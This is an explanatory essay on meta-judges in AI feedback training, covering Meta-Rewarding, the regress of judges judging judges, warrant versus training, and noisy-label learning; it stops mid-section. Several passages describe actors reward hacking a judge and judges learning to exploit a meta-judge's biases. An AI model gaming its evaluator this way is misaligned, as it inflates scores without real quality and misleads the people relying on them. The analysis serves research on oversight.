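# Must a meta-judge itself be improved? The regress of judges judging judges in AI feedback

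## Actors, judges and meta-judges in AI feedback training

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it further to give answers that people find good. This second stage requires a way to tell good answers from bad ones. People originally did this, but in AI feedback the training signals come from a model's evaluations. The actor is the model that answers the user's prompt. The judge evaluates the actor's answers, and each evaluation is called a judgment. A judgment usually contains written reasons and a score. Some schemes add a meta-judge, which evaluates judgments, for instance by picking the better of two, so that the judge can learn as well. These roles may belong to separate models or to a single model given different prompts.

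One objection to using a meta-judge is that if the judge has to improve, the meta-judge presumably does too, which would require a meta-meta-judge, and so on without end. Whether the chain must continue depends on how the training uses each verdict and what kinds of mistakes the graders make.

### Learning from a model's evaluations

AI feedback grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the actor then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used a model's comparisons to make the assistant less harmful. The model saw two answers and a principle from a short written list, and chose the answer that fitted the principle better. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues called this method "RL from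 AI Feedback". They wrote that AI supervision might work for very capable systems if the supervisor's ability grows in proportion to the actor's and the supervisor stays aligned with the intended goals.

A language model used to evaluate answers is usually called an "LLM-as-a-judge". *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the method. A judge can compare two answers and pick the better one or declare a tie, or it can grade a single answer on a scale. Including a reference solution in the prompt makes either task easier. Comparison picks up smaller differences than grading does, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of answers, while grading needs only one judgment per answer.

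Whichever form the judge uses, its verdicts can yield preference pairs, each consisting of two outputs for the same input with one marked as preferred. The standard way to train on such pairs in this literature is direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced as a simpler substitute for RLHF. DPO needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. It makes the preferred output more likely relative to the rejected one, gives most weight to pairs that the model currently puts in the wrong order, and penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model. It treats every label as correct. Because judgments are also text, DPO can train a judge on pairs of judgments in the same way as it trains an actor on pairs of answers.

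### Self-Rewarding training

In ordinary RLHF, the reward model stops learning before the actor's training begins, so it cannot improve alongside the actor. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this bottleneck by using one model as both actor and judge. They trained Llama 2 70B, an openly available model from Meta, on two small sets of examples, 3,200 written by humans to teach answering and 1,630 to teach judging. To make the judging examples, they took a version of the model trained only on answering, had it write evaluations of answers that people had already ranked, and kept the evaluations whose scores agreed with the human ranking.

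After that, the model generates its own training data. For each new prompt, it writes four answers, scores each one three times on a scale up to five, and averages the scores. The answers with the highest and lowest averages form a preference pair, unless the averages are equal. DPO on all the pairs produces the next model, which repeats the procedure.

Every training pair in this loop consists of two answers. Once the seed examples are used up, no training example marks one judgment as better than another, so the loop does not directly train the model to judge. Yuan and colleagues still expected some transfer between answering and judging, because writing an evaluation also involves following an instruction.

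The name "self-rewarding" has since spread to different methods. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) applies the judge to single steps of mathematical reasoning. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version in which the reward for an answer is the log-probability the model assigns to it. That version contains no written judgments, so a meta-judge would have nothing to grade.

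Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, regarded the missing target as a major limitation of Self-Rewarding. They argued that if the judge does not improve, training the actor can quickly reach saturation, where further rounds bring no gain. It could also end in reward hacking, where the actor raises the judge's score without raising the quality that the score is meant to measure. They called it "imperative" to improve the judge as well, and gave the model a third role for this purpose. The 2024 preprint introduces the diagnosis with "we hypothesize", which the peer-reviewed text drops. The hedge seems right, because the argument makes it plausible that a judge of fixed skill will at some stage hold the actor back, but does not show how soon.

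### One round of Meta-Rewarding

Wu and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much smaller Meta model that could already follow instructions, and first trained it on the judging examples from the Self-Rewarding work. Each round then uses 5,000 prompts. An invented example is "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?" The correct answer is that starch in the crumb recrystallises faster at fridge temperature than at room temperature.

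As actor, the model writes seven answers, with enough randomness in the sampling for them to differ. As judge, it scores each answer eleven times, every time with brief written reasons and a mark out of five. The marking scheme adds points for relevance, for covering the question, for usefulness, for clear and well-organised writing and for expert quality. The procedure discards judgments without a readable score and averages the rest. For the bread prompt the outcome might look like this (all figures invented):

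| Answer | Content | Average of 11 scores | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Starch recrystallises; long, with storage tips | 4.64 | 1,900 |
| B | Starch recrystallises; brief | 4.55 | 900 |
| C | Mentions starch, vague about the cold | 4.00 | 1,200 |
| D | Fluent but wrong: blames dry air in the fridge | 3.45 | 1,300 |
| E | One correct sentence, then a digression on mould | 3.27 | 1,500 |
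| F | Mostly about freezing bread | 2.36 | 1,400 |
| G | Hardly any explanation | 2.18 | 300 |

Self-Rewarding would pair A with G, the answers with the highest and lowest average scores. But judges tend to favour long answers, so training on pairs picked by score alone makes the actor's answers longer and longer. Wu and colleagues therefore treat all answers scoring near the top as equally good and prefer the shortest, and they reject the longest of those scoring near the bottom. A parameter ρ between 0 and 1 sets the width of the two bands. The top band runs from (1 − ρ)S<sub>max</sub> + ρS<sub>min</sub> up to S<sub>max</sub>, where S<sub>max</sub> and S<sub>min</sub> are the highest and lowest averages, and the bottom band has the same width and starts at S<sub>min</sub>. With ρ = 0.32, the value in their second round, the top band for the bread prompt begins at 3.85 and holds A, B and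 C, while the bottom band ends at 2.97 and holds F and G. The actor's preference pair is then B over F.

For each prompt, the judge's pair comes from the one answer whose scores vary most, on the reasoning that the judge is least certain there. In the example this is D, which received five 5s, five 2s and one 3. The judge gave the high scores for a clear explanation and the low ones on the grounds that dry air is not the cause.

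Now the model acts as meta-judge. It reads the prompt, answer D, the marking scheme and two of the judgments. It then writes out its reasoning and picks the judgment that is more accurate under the scheme. Eleven judgments make 55 pairs. Since a model may favour whichever text it reads first, the meta-judge compares each pair in both orders, for 110 comparisons in total.

A further correction weights each win by the position in which it occurred. A win in first position counts ω<sub>1</sub>, the share of all wins that went to the second position, and a win in second position counts ω<sub>2</sub>, the share that went to the first. If 60 percent of wins go to the first position, ω<sub>1</sub> is 0.4 and ω<sub>2</sub> is 0.6. A judgment that beats its rival in both orders then scores 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, and the rival scores 0. If the meta-judge picks the first text both times, each judgment scores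 0.4 and the two comparisons favour neither. The unequal weights matter more when one of the two comparisons ends in a tie or an unreadable verdict, because a lone win in the favoured position then counts for less.

Write B<sub>mn</sub> for the credit that judgment m has collected against judgment n. The procedure converts these credits into Elo scores, a kind of rating familiar from chess, by choosing the ratings ε that maximise

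$$\sum_{m,n} B_{mn}\,\log P_{mn}, \qquad \text{where } P_{mn}=\frac{1}{1+e^{\varepsilon_n-\varepsilon_m}}.$$

P<sub>mn</sub> is the probability that m beats n, given their ratings. It is one half when the ratings are equal and about 0.73 when m leads by one point. Maximising the sum therefore finds the ratings under which the recorded wins are most likely. The highest-rated judgment becomes the preferred member of the judge's pair, and the lowest-rated becomes the rejected one.

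For the bread prompt, the tournament might rank a severe judgment that explains the role of starch highest and an uncritical judgment that gives a 5 lowest. DPO would then push the judge towards checking the explanation. But the tournament could also produce the opposite ranking. No step of the round compares the meta-judge's choice with an outside source on bread, and the marking scheme its prompt refers to has no separate point for factual accuracy.

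A final filter drops pairs whose preferred judgment exceeds a set length, because the meta-judge, like the judge, tends to favour length. DPO then trains the model on the answer pairs and the judgment pairs together, and the resulting model fills all three roles in the next round. Wu and colleagues ran four rounds and used judgment pairs only in the first two. The meta-judge has no preference pairs of its own in any round, but it still changes because it shares its weights with the actor and the judge.

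### Training, selecting and measuring

The word "meta-judge" also covers systems that are not used to train any model. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys both kinds together as "judges of judges". That grouping is reasonable for a survey, but the regress objection applies differently to each kind.

In Meta-Rewarding, the meta-judge's verdicts become training data that changes the judge. In *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* (2025), several models score a set of existing judgments, and the method keeps those whose combined score passes a threshold. This improves the set of judgments that somebody goes on to use but leaves the judge unchanged. Silva and colleagues also report on a system whose meta-judge reads a pool of judgments and either selects the strongest or writes its own final verdict. The same model could be used either to select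 judgments or to train a judge, and *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* lists training judges on such scores as future work. A wrong selection spoils one verdict, whereas a wrong preference pair alters the judge's weights and so may alter its verdicts on prompts that the meta-judge never saw.

Meta-evaluation, by contrast, measures how good a judge is. It requires a ground truth, meaning the correct verdict from a source other than the judge being tested. For open-ended questions, researchers mostly use human preferences as a stand-in. Zheng and colleagues, for example, measured how often a judge agreed with the votes of experts and of users on a public website. Other studies, such as *Judging the Judges* (2026) and *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), look for particular biases, the latter in judges that handle images as well as text. Meta-evaluation provides no training signal and doesn't itself change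 the judge, though a developer may decide to retrain the judge based on the result.

### Independent error, systematic error and two senses of "fixed"

Repeated judging, as in the eleven scores per answer, helps against some mistakes and does nothing about others. An independent error varies at random between samples. A systematic error recurs on the same kind of case. For a score the difference is easy to write down:

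score = true quality + b + e

Here b is the systematic error for that kind of case, and e is the independent error, which averages zero. Averaging N judgments reduces the variance of e from σ² to σ²/N, so averaging eleven judgments shrinks its typical size by a factor of about 3.3 but leaves b unchanged. Suppose answer D deserves a 2. Its average of 3.45 comes from widely scattered scores, and a hundred more judgments would make that average more precise but would not bring it to 2. If the judge generally scores fluent wrong answers about a point and a half too high, this is systematic error, and the scatter partly hides it.

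The choice of eleven judgments is consistent with this. The preprint of *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports in a footnote that early experiments with more than eleven gave similar or worse agreement with human judgments. Agreement would be expected to level off if averaging had already removed most of the independent error, but a footnote about early experiments is weak evidence that this was the cause.

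Judges make well-documented systematic errors. Zheng and colleagues gave judges two similar answers and then swapped their order. GPT-4, the most consistent of the three models tested, returned the same verdict in 65 percent of cases and mostly favoured whichever answer came first in the rest. *MM-JudgeBias* still finds sensitivity to order in recent multimodal judges. Length bias is also well known, but its direction depends on the model. *Judging the Judges* reports that when one answer was an expanded version of the other, some judges favoured the longer one, Claude leaned towards the shorter, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. A systematic error therefore depends on the judge and the kind of case. When its form is known, a designer can sometimes cancel it. For example, comparing the answers in both orders cancels position bias, while taking more samples in the same order does not.

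All this applies to meta-judges too, so a meta-judge that "stays fixed" can mean two things. A frozen meta-judge keeps the same weights and prompt while the judge is trained. A constant-accuracy meta-judge picks the better judgment equally often as the judge changes. Freezing does not guarantee constant accuracy. For example, a frozen meta-judge might pick correctly in 90 percent of pairs where one judgment contains a blunder and in 60 percent of pairs where the difference is subtle. When four pairs in five contain a blunder, it is right 84 percent of the time. If the judge learns to avoid blunders, so that only one pair in five contains one, the meta-judge's accuracy falls to 66 percent.

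## The regress objection, premise by premise

Wu and colleagues built a meta-judge because they thought that a judge has to improve. The regress objection applies the same reasoning to the meta-judge. It has four premises:

1. An actor that learns from a judge that does not improve will saturate or learn to exploit the judge.
2. So the judge must improve.
3. A judge improves only through feedback from an evaluator above it.
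4. Whatever holds of the judge holds of that evaluator as well.

If all four premises are true, the meta-judge must improve too. That requires feedback from a meta-meta-judge, which needs its own evaluator, and so on without end.

The objection has force because premise 1 is Wu and colleagues' own reason for adding a meta-judge. A critic therefore needs no outside assumption about how judges fail, and a defender who rejects the premise gives up much of the reason for training the judge.

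No particular author makes the objection in this form, but similar ones have been published. The closest wording is "Every judge needs a judge", from *Grading the Graders* (2026), which sorts ways of checking a language model's reasoning into six levels. The paper calls a chain of judges that rests on nothing "trust recursion". That term concerns whether anyone should trust the judges, not whether the judges can learn.

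### How well the premises hold up

Premise 1 has support beyond Wu and colleagues. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) also describes learned judges as limited by their own competence and as targets for optimisation. But the premise leaves open how soon saturation begins. For comparison, Wu and colleagues also trained their starting model on answer pairs alone, with no judgment pairs. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2, in which a GPT-4 model compares answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The length-corrected win rate rose from 25.5 to 35.5 percent over four rounds. Only 0.6 points of that gain came in the last round, which looks like saturation.

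The judges behind that gain were poor. Wu and colleagues used two tests to measure how often each version of the model agreed with GPT-4 about which of two answers was better. In one, the model picked the best and worst of seven answers, and GPT-4 then compared the two. The other used 170 pairs that GPT-4 had already ranked the same way regardless of which answer came first. Every judge that supplied training data for the four rounds scored between 51 and 62 percent on both tests, where guessing would give 50. GPT-4 is only a stand-in for ground truth, and a GPT-4 model also graded the win rates, so some of the gain may reflect its preferences. Even so, an actor seems able to gain about ten points from a weak judge that gets no further training in judging. Premise 1 is plausible as a claim about what happens eventually, but it's wrong if it means that the actor stops improving as soon as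 the judge does.

Premise 2 follows from premise 1 only if the actor has to keep improving past the point where the judge limits it. A developer who wants an assistant that explains kitchen science correctly may reach that goal before then. "Must improve" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the judge has to get better by some amount, in which case a finite number of levels may be enough, or that it has to keep getting better for as long as the actor does. Only the second reading creates a problem for the judge at the top of the chain.

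Premises 3 and 4 are the weakest. Taken literally, premise 3 is false, because a judge can also improve by training on questions with known answers, by getting better evidence, or by learning from agreement among several judgments. In the comparison run, a judge improved without a meta-judge or any of these. It started at 61.7 percent agreement with GPT-4 on the pairs it picked itself, dropped to about 55 percent for two rounds, and ended at 64.4 percent. The judge with a meta-judge ended at 64.5 percent. On the pairs that GPT-4 had ranked, the judge without a meta-judge ended at 53.0 percent and the one with a meta-judge at 57.4 percent, a difference of only about eight pairs out of 170. So the meta-judge may have helped, but the judge could improve somewhat without it.

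A defender of premise 3 could answer that known answers are also "feedback from above", as are the human rankings behind the judge's first training examples. This would save premise 3 but make premise 4 false. An answer key can keep providing useful feedback without improving, so if it counts as an evaluator above the judge, what holds of the judge does not hold of every such evaluator.

Premise 4 is appealing because of a general rule that seems to lie behind premise 1: any learner with a fixed evaluator will eventually saturate or exploit it. If the rule is true, a judge that learns from a fixed meta-judge will eventually stop improving or start writing judgments that merely score well with the meta-judge, but it could still improve before then. The regress objection depends on a much stronger rule, that a learner gains *nothing* from a fixed evaluator. The ten points in the comparison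 run count against that rule, and simple arithmetic shows that a judge can learn from a meta-judge whose accuracy never rises.

The two roles also involve different tasks. A judge has to find what is wrong with an answer unaided, while a meta-judge compares two judgments, one of which may already contain the error's explanation. In the bread example, the severe judgment of answer D contains the right cause, so the meta-judge only has to recognise a good explanation, which may be easier than coming up with one. But this advantage disappears when both judgments miss the error, and it shrinks when they differ only in some fine point.

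Part of premise 4 still holds. A meta-judge is usually a language model with the same kinds of bias as the judge, and a judge under training can learn to exploit it, just as an actor can exploit a judge. These are good reasons to worry about a particular meta-judge, but they don't show that it needs another model above it before its feedback can improve the judge.

### A better teacher or a proof of reliability

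The objection conflates two regresses. The first is about training. Each level can improve only if the level above it improves, so every teacher needs a better teacher. The second is about warrant, meaning a good reason to rely on something. Someone must show that each level is reliable, and whoever shows this must be reliable too.

A judge can learn from a meta-judge that picks the better judgment three times out of four, even if nobody has measured that accuracy. Without the measurement, though, developers have no good reason to expect the judge to learn. Meta-evaluation can also give developers a reason to trust a judge without teaching the judge anything.

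William Alston described the underlying mistake in "Level Confusions in Epistemology" (1980). People confuse being justified in a belief with being justified in believing that they are justified. They make a similar mistake about reliability. A source can be reliable without anyone having shown that it is. For example, a thermometer can be accurate before anyone has calibrated it, and children learn about the world by looking at it long before they could defend the reliability of eyesight.

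The argument that an unverified meta-judge can't improve a judge is therefore a level confusion. If the meta-judge's labels are mostly right, DPO will tend to improve the judge, whether or not anyone has checked them. But Alston's point gives no reason to think that any particular meta-judge is reliable. DPO would run just as smoothly on mostly wrong labels, and a developer deciding whether to release the resulting model needs to know whether the labels were mostly right.

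Most published arguments about who checks the checkers concern warrant, meaning whether we are justified in trusting a checker. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no general procedure can certify that a fully general AI system is safe. Putting a second such system in charge of the first only moves the problem up a level, because the second can't be certified either. The paper presents this as a formal counterpart of the "verifier regress" that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy described in 2017. But this argument is about permanent certainty for any system, whereas a meta-judge that teaches a judge to spot false explanations of stale bread only has to be right often enough on the judgments it is given. So even if the impossibility result is sound, it doesn't show that training needs an endless chain of judges.

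Silva and colleagues reach a more modest conclusion that matters for both regresses. They think adding layers of language-model judges has limited value, because the models share similar biases and meta-judging mostly checks internal consistency rather than truth. If the judge and the meta-judge both accept the mistaken claim that fridges dry out bread, their agreement is poor evidence that the claim is true. The meta-judge's feedback is also poor training for the judge, because it will reward judgments that contain the mistake.

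Getting warrant from outside the chain of judges requires ground-truth labels. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* considers methods that grade a model with many cheap verdicts from a model judge and correct them with a few ground-truth labels. When the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, these methods can reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed by at most half. This makes it hard to check the strongest models with few labels. But the number needed is finite, and getting them does not require another judge.

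### When a regress does harm

An infinite series can be harmless if its first member does not depend on the later ones. For example, if it is true that bread goes stale, then it is true that this is true, and so on without end. A regress is vicious when each member must first get what it is supposed to provide from the next member. Suppose someone wants to borrow a cup of sugar, but every neighbour on the street has to borrow it from the next house before lending it. No sugar ever arrives, however long the street is. But if one household already has sugar, the borrowing can end there.

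The training regress would be vicious only if a meta-judge could not help improve a judge until a higher evaluator had trained it. But a language model has already learned a great deal from predicting text, and often from human examples, so it can start with some ability to tell good judgments from bad ones. If that ability is later no longer enough, the developers might want a stronger meta-judge or one more level. The first improvement would not have depended on either, and no training run needs infinitely many levels at once.

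Warrant is harder to establish. If nobody may rely on a source until another source has shown it to be reliable, nobody may ever rely on anything. That rule would disqualify human experts and thermometers along with meta-judges, which is a reason to reject it. It is more sensible to demand *some* evidence about the particular judge in question. For example, someone can check whether a judge is trustworthy on kitchen science by testing it on questions with known answers. But if the doubt is whether language models' verdicts deserve trust at all, adding another language model does not resolve it. The objection is therefore strongest against anyone who offers one more model as the *only* reason to trust the models below it.

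### Stop, go round in a circle or go on for ever

A chain of justification must stop somewhere, return to an earlier point, or go on forever. Philosophers call this the Münchhausen trilemma, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. The trilemma is about justification, but we can use the same three categories to classify the ways of arranging judges in training.

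The simplest way to stop the regress is to freeze the meta-judge and put nothing above it. This can work for training if the meta-judge is accurate enough. But unless someone tests the meta-judge against something else, we are only assuming that its judgments are warranted.

A chain of judges can also end at something other than a judge. According to *Grading the Graders*, this can be a procedure that settles a question mechanically, a definition, or a conventional standard, just as the calibration of measuring instruments ends at units fixed by definition. The paper's own system uses different endpoints for different tasks. For example, a mathematical solver checks sets of solutions, while a medical judge is checked against the case data. No single endpoint works for every chain, because Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, rules out a general procedure for deciding what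 programs will do. The useful question is therefore what ends a particular chain and how much that endpoint covers.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) ends a related regress in a similar way. It considers a system that has to halt when its own processing breaks down. A monitor that must reason to detect the fault depends on the same faulty capacity, so it needs a second monitor, which needs a third. The paper proposes a direct interrupt that involves no reasoning, somewhat like a fuse. This removes the need for another reasoning monitor, though engineers would still have to check whether the interrupt fires at the right moments. Many qualities that a judge of open-ended answers has to assess, such as how helpful an explanation is, have no obvious equivalent of a fuse or solver.

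Using one model in every role turns the chain of judges into a circle. Relying on agreement among several judges does the same if each judge is supported only by the others' verdicts. A circle gives little justification for trusting a verdict, because a model that is wrong about dry air can write the bad answer, score it highly and then approve the score. In training, though, one version of the model grades the judgments that train the next version, so later versions can improve without contradiction. Whether they do depends on how often the grades are right and which mistakes recur.

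Nobody can run an endless series of judges, so anyone who keeps adding judges needs a reason to think the series gets easier to manage. Recursive supervision relies on the hope that each further level poses an easier task, until a person or a simple check can handle it. The series would then end at that level, but if the tasks don't get easier, adding levels only postpones the problem.

### Semantic laundering

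In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue that schemes in which models judge models are circular however good the evaluator is. They start with agents, which are language models that can call software tools. The surrounding program typically treats whatever a tool returns as an observation, even if the tool is itself a language model. If an agent calls a "risk expert" tool to assess a task and a second model answers "High risk", the program treats this guess the same way as a record from a database. They call it semantic laundering when a claim gains standing this way without gaining any evidence.

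Their definition of warrant has two parts: the observations that support a claim, and the accepted rules of inference that lead from those observations to the claim. A further step adds warrant only if it brings in a new observation or a new rule whose correctness someone has established independently. Their main theorem then makes three assumptions about the program:

- It treats the outputs of the agent and of its tools as the same type of statement.
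- It accepts every tool result as an observation.
- It lets statements from language models influence how much standing other statements get.

Under these assumptions, a model's claim can gain standing from another claim produced by the same kind of process, with no observation in between. A stronger second model would not help, because it too would produce a claim rather than an observation. Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that evaluation is "structurally unsound" when a judge and an agent share one space of statements in this way. As a remedy, they propose labeling each tool by what it does. Sensors, database queries, and fixed computations on existing observations may supply observations, but language models may not.

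The argument applies fairly well to Meta-Rewarding, since no outside source backs the meta-judge's choice. Romanchuk and Bondar have a strong case that the meta-judge's approval gives people no new reason to believe the judgment.

But their conclusion depends heavily on how they define warrant. They state that the quality of the component that produces a claim makes no difference to the claim's warrant. On this view, a verdict from an evaluator known to be right 99 times out of 100 has no more warrant than a coin toss, unless the evaluator's track record is included as an observation. Philosophers who think reliability can justify a belief would reject this. The theorem is also conditional, as its authors acknowledge, and they support it with sketches of program code rather than experiments.

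Someone who accepts the definition can still believe that the judge improves. Romanchuk and Bondar's result is about what entitles people to believe a verdict, whereas training depends on whether the labels favour the better judgment. The labels may do this without new observations. A model that knows about starch from its original training may overlook the point when it scores an answer but recognise it when it compares two judgments. DPO can then make the judge use this knowledge more often. But this training doesn't help with facts the model never learned, or with mistakes it makes in both roles.

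Computer scientist Laura Dietz gives an example from search systems and systems that write answers from retrieved documents. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* reports that using a model judge to reorder the results of real competition entries improves their quality, and that the improvement holds up when people assess the results afterwards. But Dietz explains in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* that when the same judge also grades the systems, they drift towards whatever it recognises, and checking the judge against a fixed set of old human assessments stops being meaningful. She therefore wants people to take part in every round of evaluation. The gains in this case are real, but it takes human assessment to establish that. The example is only indirect evidence about meta-judges, since reordering results improves the output without changing the judge.

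It is less clear how much a closed circle can achieve. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* finds that the strongest demonstrated self-improvement comes from systems with more reliable outside checks, such as tests and compilers for program code. Learned judges rank below these, and a model's confidence in its own answers ranks lowest. The survey presents this ranking as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law, and tasks with good outside checks may also be the ones where progress is easiest to demonstrate.

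## What a judge can learn from a meta-judge that never improves

A judge can become more accurate than the meta-judge that trains it, provided the meta-judge's mistakes follow no pattern the judge could learn. Suppose a meta-judge picks the better judgment 60 percent of the time, errs at random otherwise, and never improves. A judge that memorised its verdicts would also be right 60 percent of the time. But training fits the judge to thousands of verdicts at once, and because the mistakes are random, they largely cancel out. The mathematics behind this predates language models and is the best argument for a meta-judge with constant accuracy.

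### Learning from labels that are often wrong

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) studies a learner that has to find a correct yes-or-no rule from labelled examples. One illustration is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from inspections that sometimes miss hidden goods or catch an innocent traveller. Each label is independently wrong with the same probability η, which is below one half. The learner has a finite list of candidate rules and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest labels.

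To see why this works, let d be the share of cases on which a candidate rule differs from the correct one. The candidate disagrees with a label when exactly one of the two is wrong, so its expected rate of disagreement is

$$d(1-\eta) + (1-d)\eta = \eta + d(1-2\eta).$$

The correct rule has d = 0, so it disagrees with a share η of the labels, and every other rule disagrees with more. If the meta-judge is right with probability p, then η = 1 − p, and a candidate rule's disagreement rate exceeds the correct rule's by d(2p − 1).

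Suppose a judge grading explanations of why bread goes stale can either check the cause given in each one or use a shortcut that misjudges one answer in ten. If the meta-judge is right 60 percent of the time, proper checking conflicts with 40 percent of its verdicts and the shortcut with 42 percent. If it is right 90 percent of the time, the figures are 10 and 18 percent. The two-point gap in the first case is hard to detect in a hundred verdicts but obvious in ten thousand.

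Halving the gap quadruples the number of examples needed to detect it, because chance fluctuations shrink only with the square root of that number. The number needed therefore grows roughly as 1/(2p − 1)². Compared with a meta-judge that is always right, one with p = 0.9 requires about 1.6 times as many examples, one with p = 0.75 requires 4 times as many, and one with p = 0.6 requires 25 times as many. At p = 0.51 the requirement is 2,500 times as many, so a meta-judge that is better than chance can still be useless in practice.

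The learner doesn't need to be given η in advance. Angluin and Laird showed that it can estimate η from how often the best-fitting rule disagrees with the labels. But it must assume that η is below one half. If the labels are wrong 60 percent of the time, a learner that treats them as mostly right will settle on the opposite of the correct rule, even though they carry as much information as labels that are right 60 percent of the time.

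Angluin and Laird also proved that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be computationally infeasible, even for very simple rules. They gave an efficient method for one class of logical formulas. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, showed how to adapt many other efficient algorithms to random label errors at any rate below one half. These proofs don't cover a language model trained with DPO. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) comes closer because it analyses preference pairs whose labels are randomly flipped with probability ε. There, the factor 1 − 2ε, which equals 2p − 1, limits how sharply the data single out the right model.

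All of this depends on the errors being random. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) explains that if an adversary chooses which examples to corrupt, the learner's error rate essentially can't fall below the noise rate. A meta-judge that is right 60 percent of the time could then limit the judge to about 60 percent accuracy. Real meta-judges' errors fall somewhere between random and adversarial, because many are systematic but nobody chooses them to do the most damage.

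### A judge that overtakes its meta-judge

An invented model shows how this could play out over several rounds of training. Suppose the judge evaluates each case twice and is right with probability q each time. If the two judgments disagree, the meta-judge picks one and is right with probability p. The developers then retrain the judge so that it is right as often as the winning judgments were.

Both judgments are right with probability q², and they disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). The judge's new accuracy is therefore

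$$q' = q^2 + 2q(1-q)p = q + q(1-q)(2p-1).$$

The judge improves whenever p is above one half and q is neither 0 nor 1. If the judge starts at 0.6 and the meta-judge stays at 0.6, the judge's accuracy rises from 0.600 to 0.648, 0.694 and 0.736 in the first three rounds, and passes 0.9 in the ninth. With a meta-judge that is right 90 percent of the time, it passes 0.9 in two rounds. In both cases the judge's accuracy keeps rising towards 1.

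A judge with 90 percent accuracy can still learn from a meta-judge with 60 percent accuracy, because the meta-judge only decides cases where the judge's two judgments conflict. When the judge is right both times, the meta-judge can't make the result worse. So the meta-judge can be less accurate overall than the judge, as long as it is right about more than half of the conflicts.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) found the same condition for a different training method, reinforcement learning in which a checker marks each answer right or wrong. In their equations, the outcome depends on J, the rate at which the checker accepts good answers minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones. If the checker has the same accuracy p on good and bad answers, J is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Bad answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. If J is zero, training favours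 neither good nor bad answers.

To test this, they trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small openly available model, to write Python programs, and deliberately added errors to the rewards. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Rad and colleagues conclude that, when J is positive, noise slows learning but doesn't change the eventual outcome. They estimate that training with J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with perfect rewards.

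That estimate looks too optimistic for the late stages. By their own formulas, the share of bad answers eventually shrinks with training time t as 1/t² under a perfect checker, but only as 1/t under one that sometimes rejects good answers. The experiment also tested the favourable case, because the corruption was synthetic noise rather than a model's recurring mistakes. Still, it shows that a checker with a fixed and considerable error rate can keep improving a real language model.

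### Why average accuracy can mislead

A meta-judge's accuracy may differ between two kinds of answer: "polished" answers, which are fluent enough to hide their mistakes, and "plain" answers, which are not. In this example, the meta-judge does well on plain answers but tends to prefer lenient judgments of polished ones. The table compares three invented meta-judges, each used to train a judge that starts at 60 percent accuracy on both kinds of answer.

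| Meta-judge | Accuracy on plain answers | Accuracy on polished answers | Average accuracy | Judge after 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 12 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blind spot | 60% | 60% | 60% | 64.8% | 73.6% | 95.1% | 100% |
| Small blind spot (polished answers are 20% of cases) | 70% | 20% | 60% | 64.8% | 71.5% | 79.8% | 80% |
| Large blind spot (polished answers are 45% of cases) | 80% | 40% | 62% | 65.8% | 71.6% | 60.0% | 55% |

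The formula applies to each kind of case separately. The judge's accuracy rises towards 100 percent on cases where the meta-judge beats chance and falls towards zero on cases where the meta-judge does worse than chance. The judge's final accuracy is therefore the share of cases on which the meta-judge beats chance, which can't be worked out from the meta-judge's average accuracy.

The meta-judge with the large blind spot is the most troubling example. It has the highest average accuracy and produces the best judge after one round, although the three judges are then within about a point of each other. Its judge peaks at nearly 72 percent in the third round, then falls to 60 and finally to 55, because it has little left to learn about plain answers and keeps getting worse at polished ones. Wu and colleagues trained their judge on judgment pairs for only two rounds. If real training moved at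 a similar pace, two rounds would be too few to tell a good meta-judge from one that eventually makes its judge worse.

The model also suggests that developers should focus on improving the last meta-judge's accuracy on polished answers. Raising that accuracy from 40 to 55 percent would lift the meta-judge's average to about 69 percent, and the judge's accuracy would then tend towards 100 percent. Raising the meta-judge's accuracy on plain answers from 80 to 95 percent would lift its average slightly more, to about 70 percent, but the judge's accuracy would still end up at 55 percent.

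Angluin and Laird gave an even simpler example in 1988. There are two cases, and the correct answer to both is yes. The rare case makes up 10 percent of the examples, and 60 percent of its labels are wrong. In the common case, 48 percent are wrong. Overall, just under half the labels are wrong, so the correct rule disagrees with 49.2 percent of them. A rule that answers no only to the rare case disagrees with 47.2 percent. A learner that minimises disagreement will therefore choose the wrong rule, and more data will make that choice more certain. It will still get the common case right, even though only 52 percent of the labels there are correct.

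### What the model leaves out

The formula for q' depends on several simplifications, and some of them matter a great deal:

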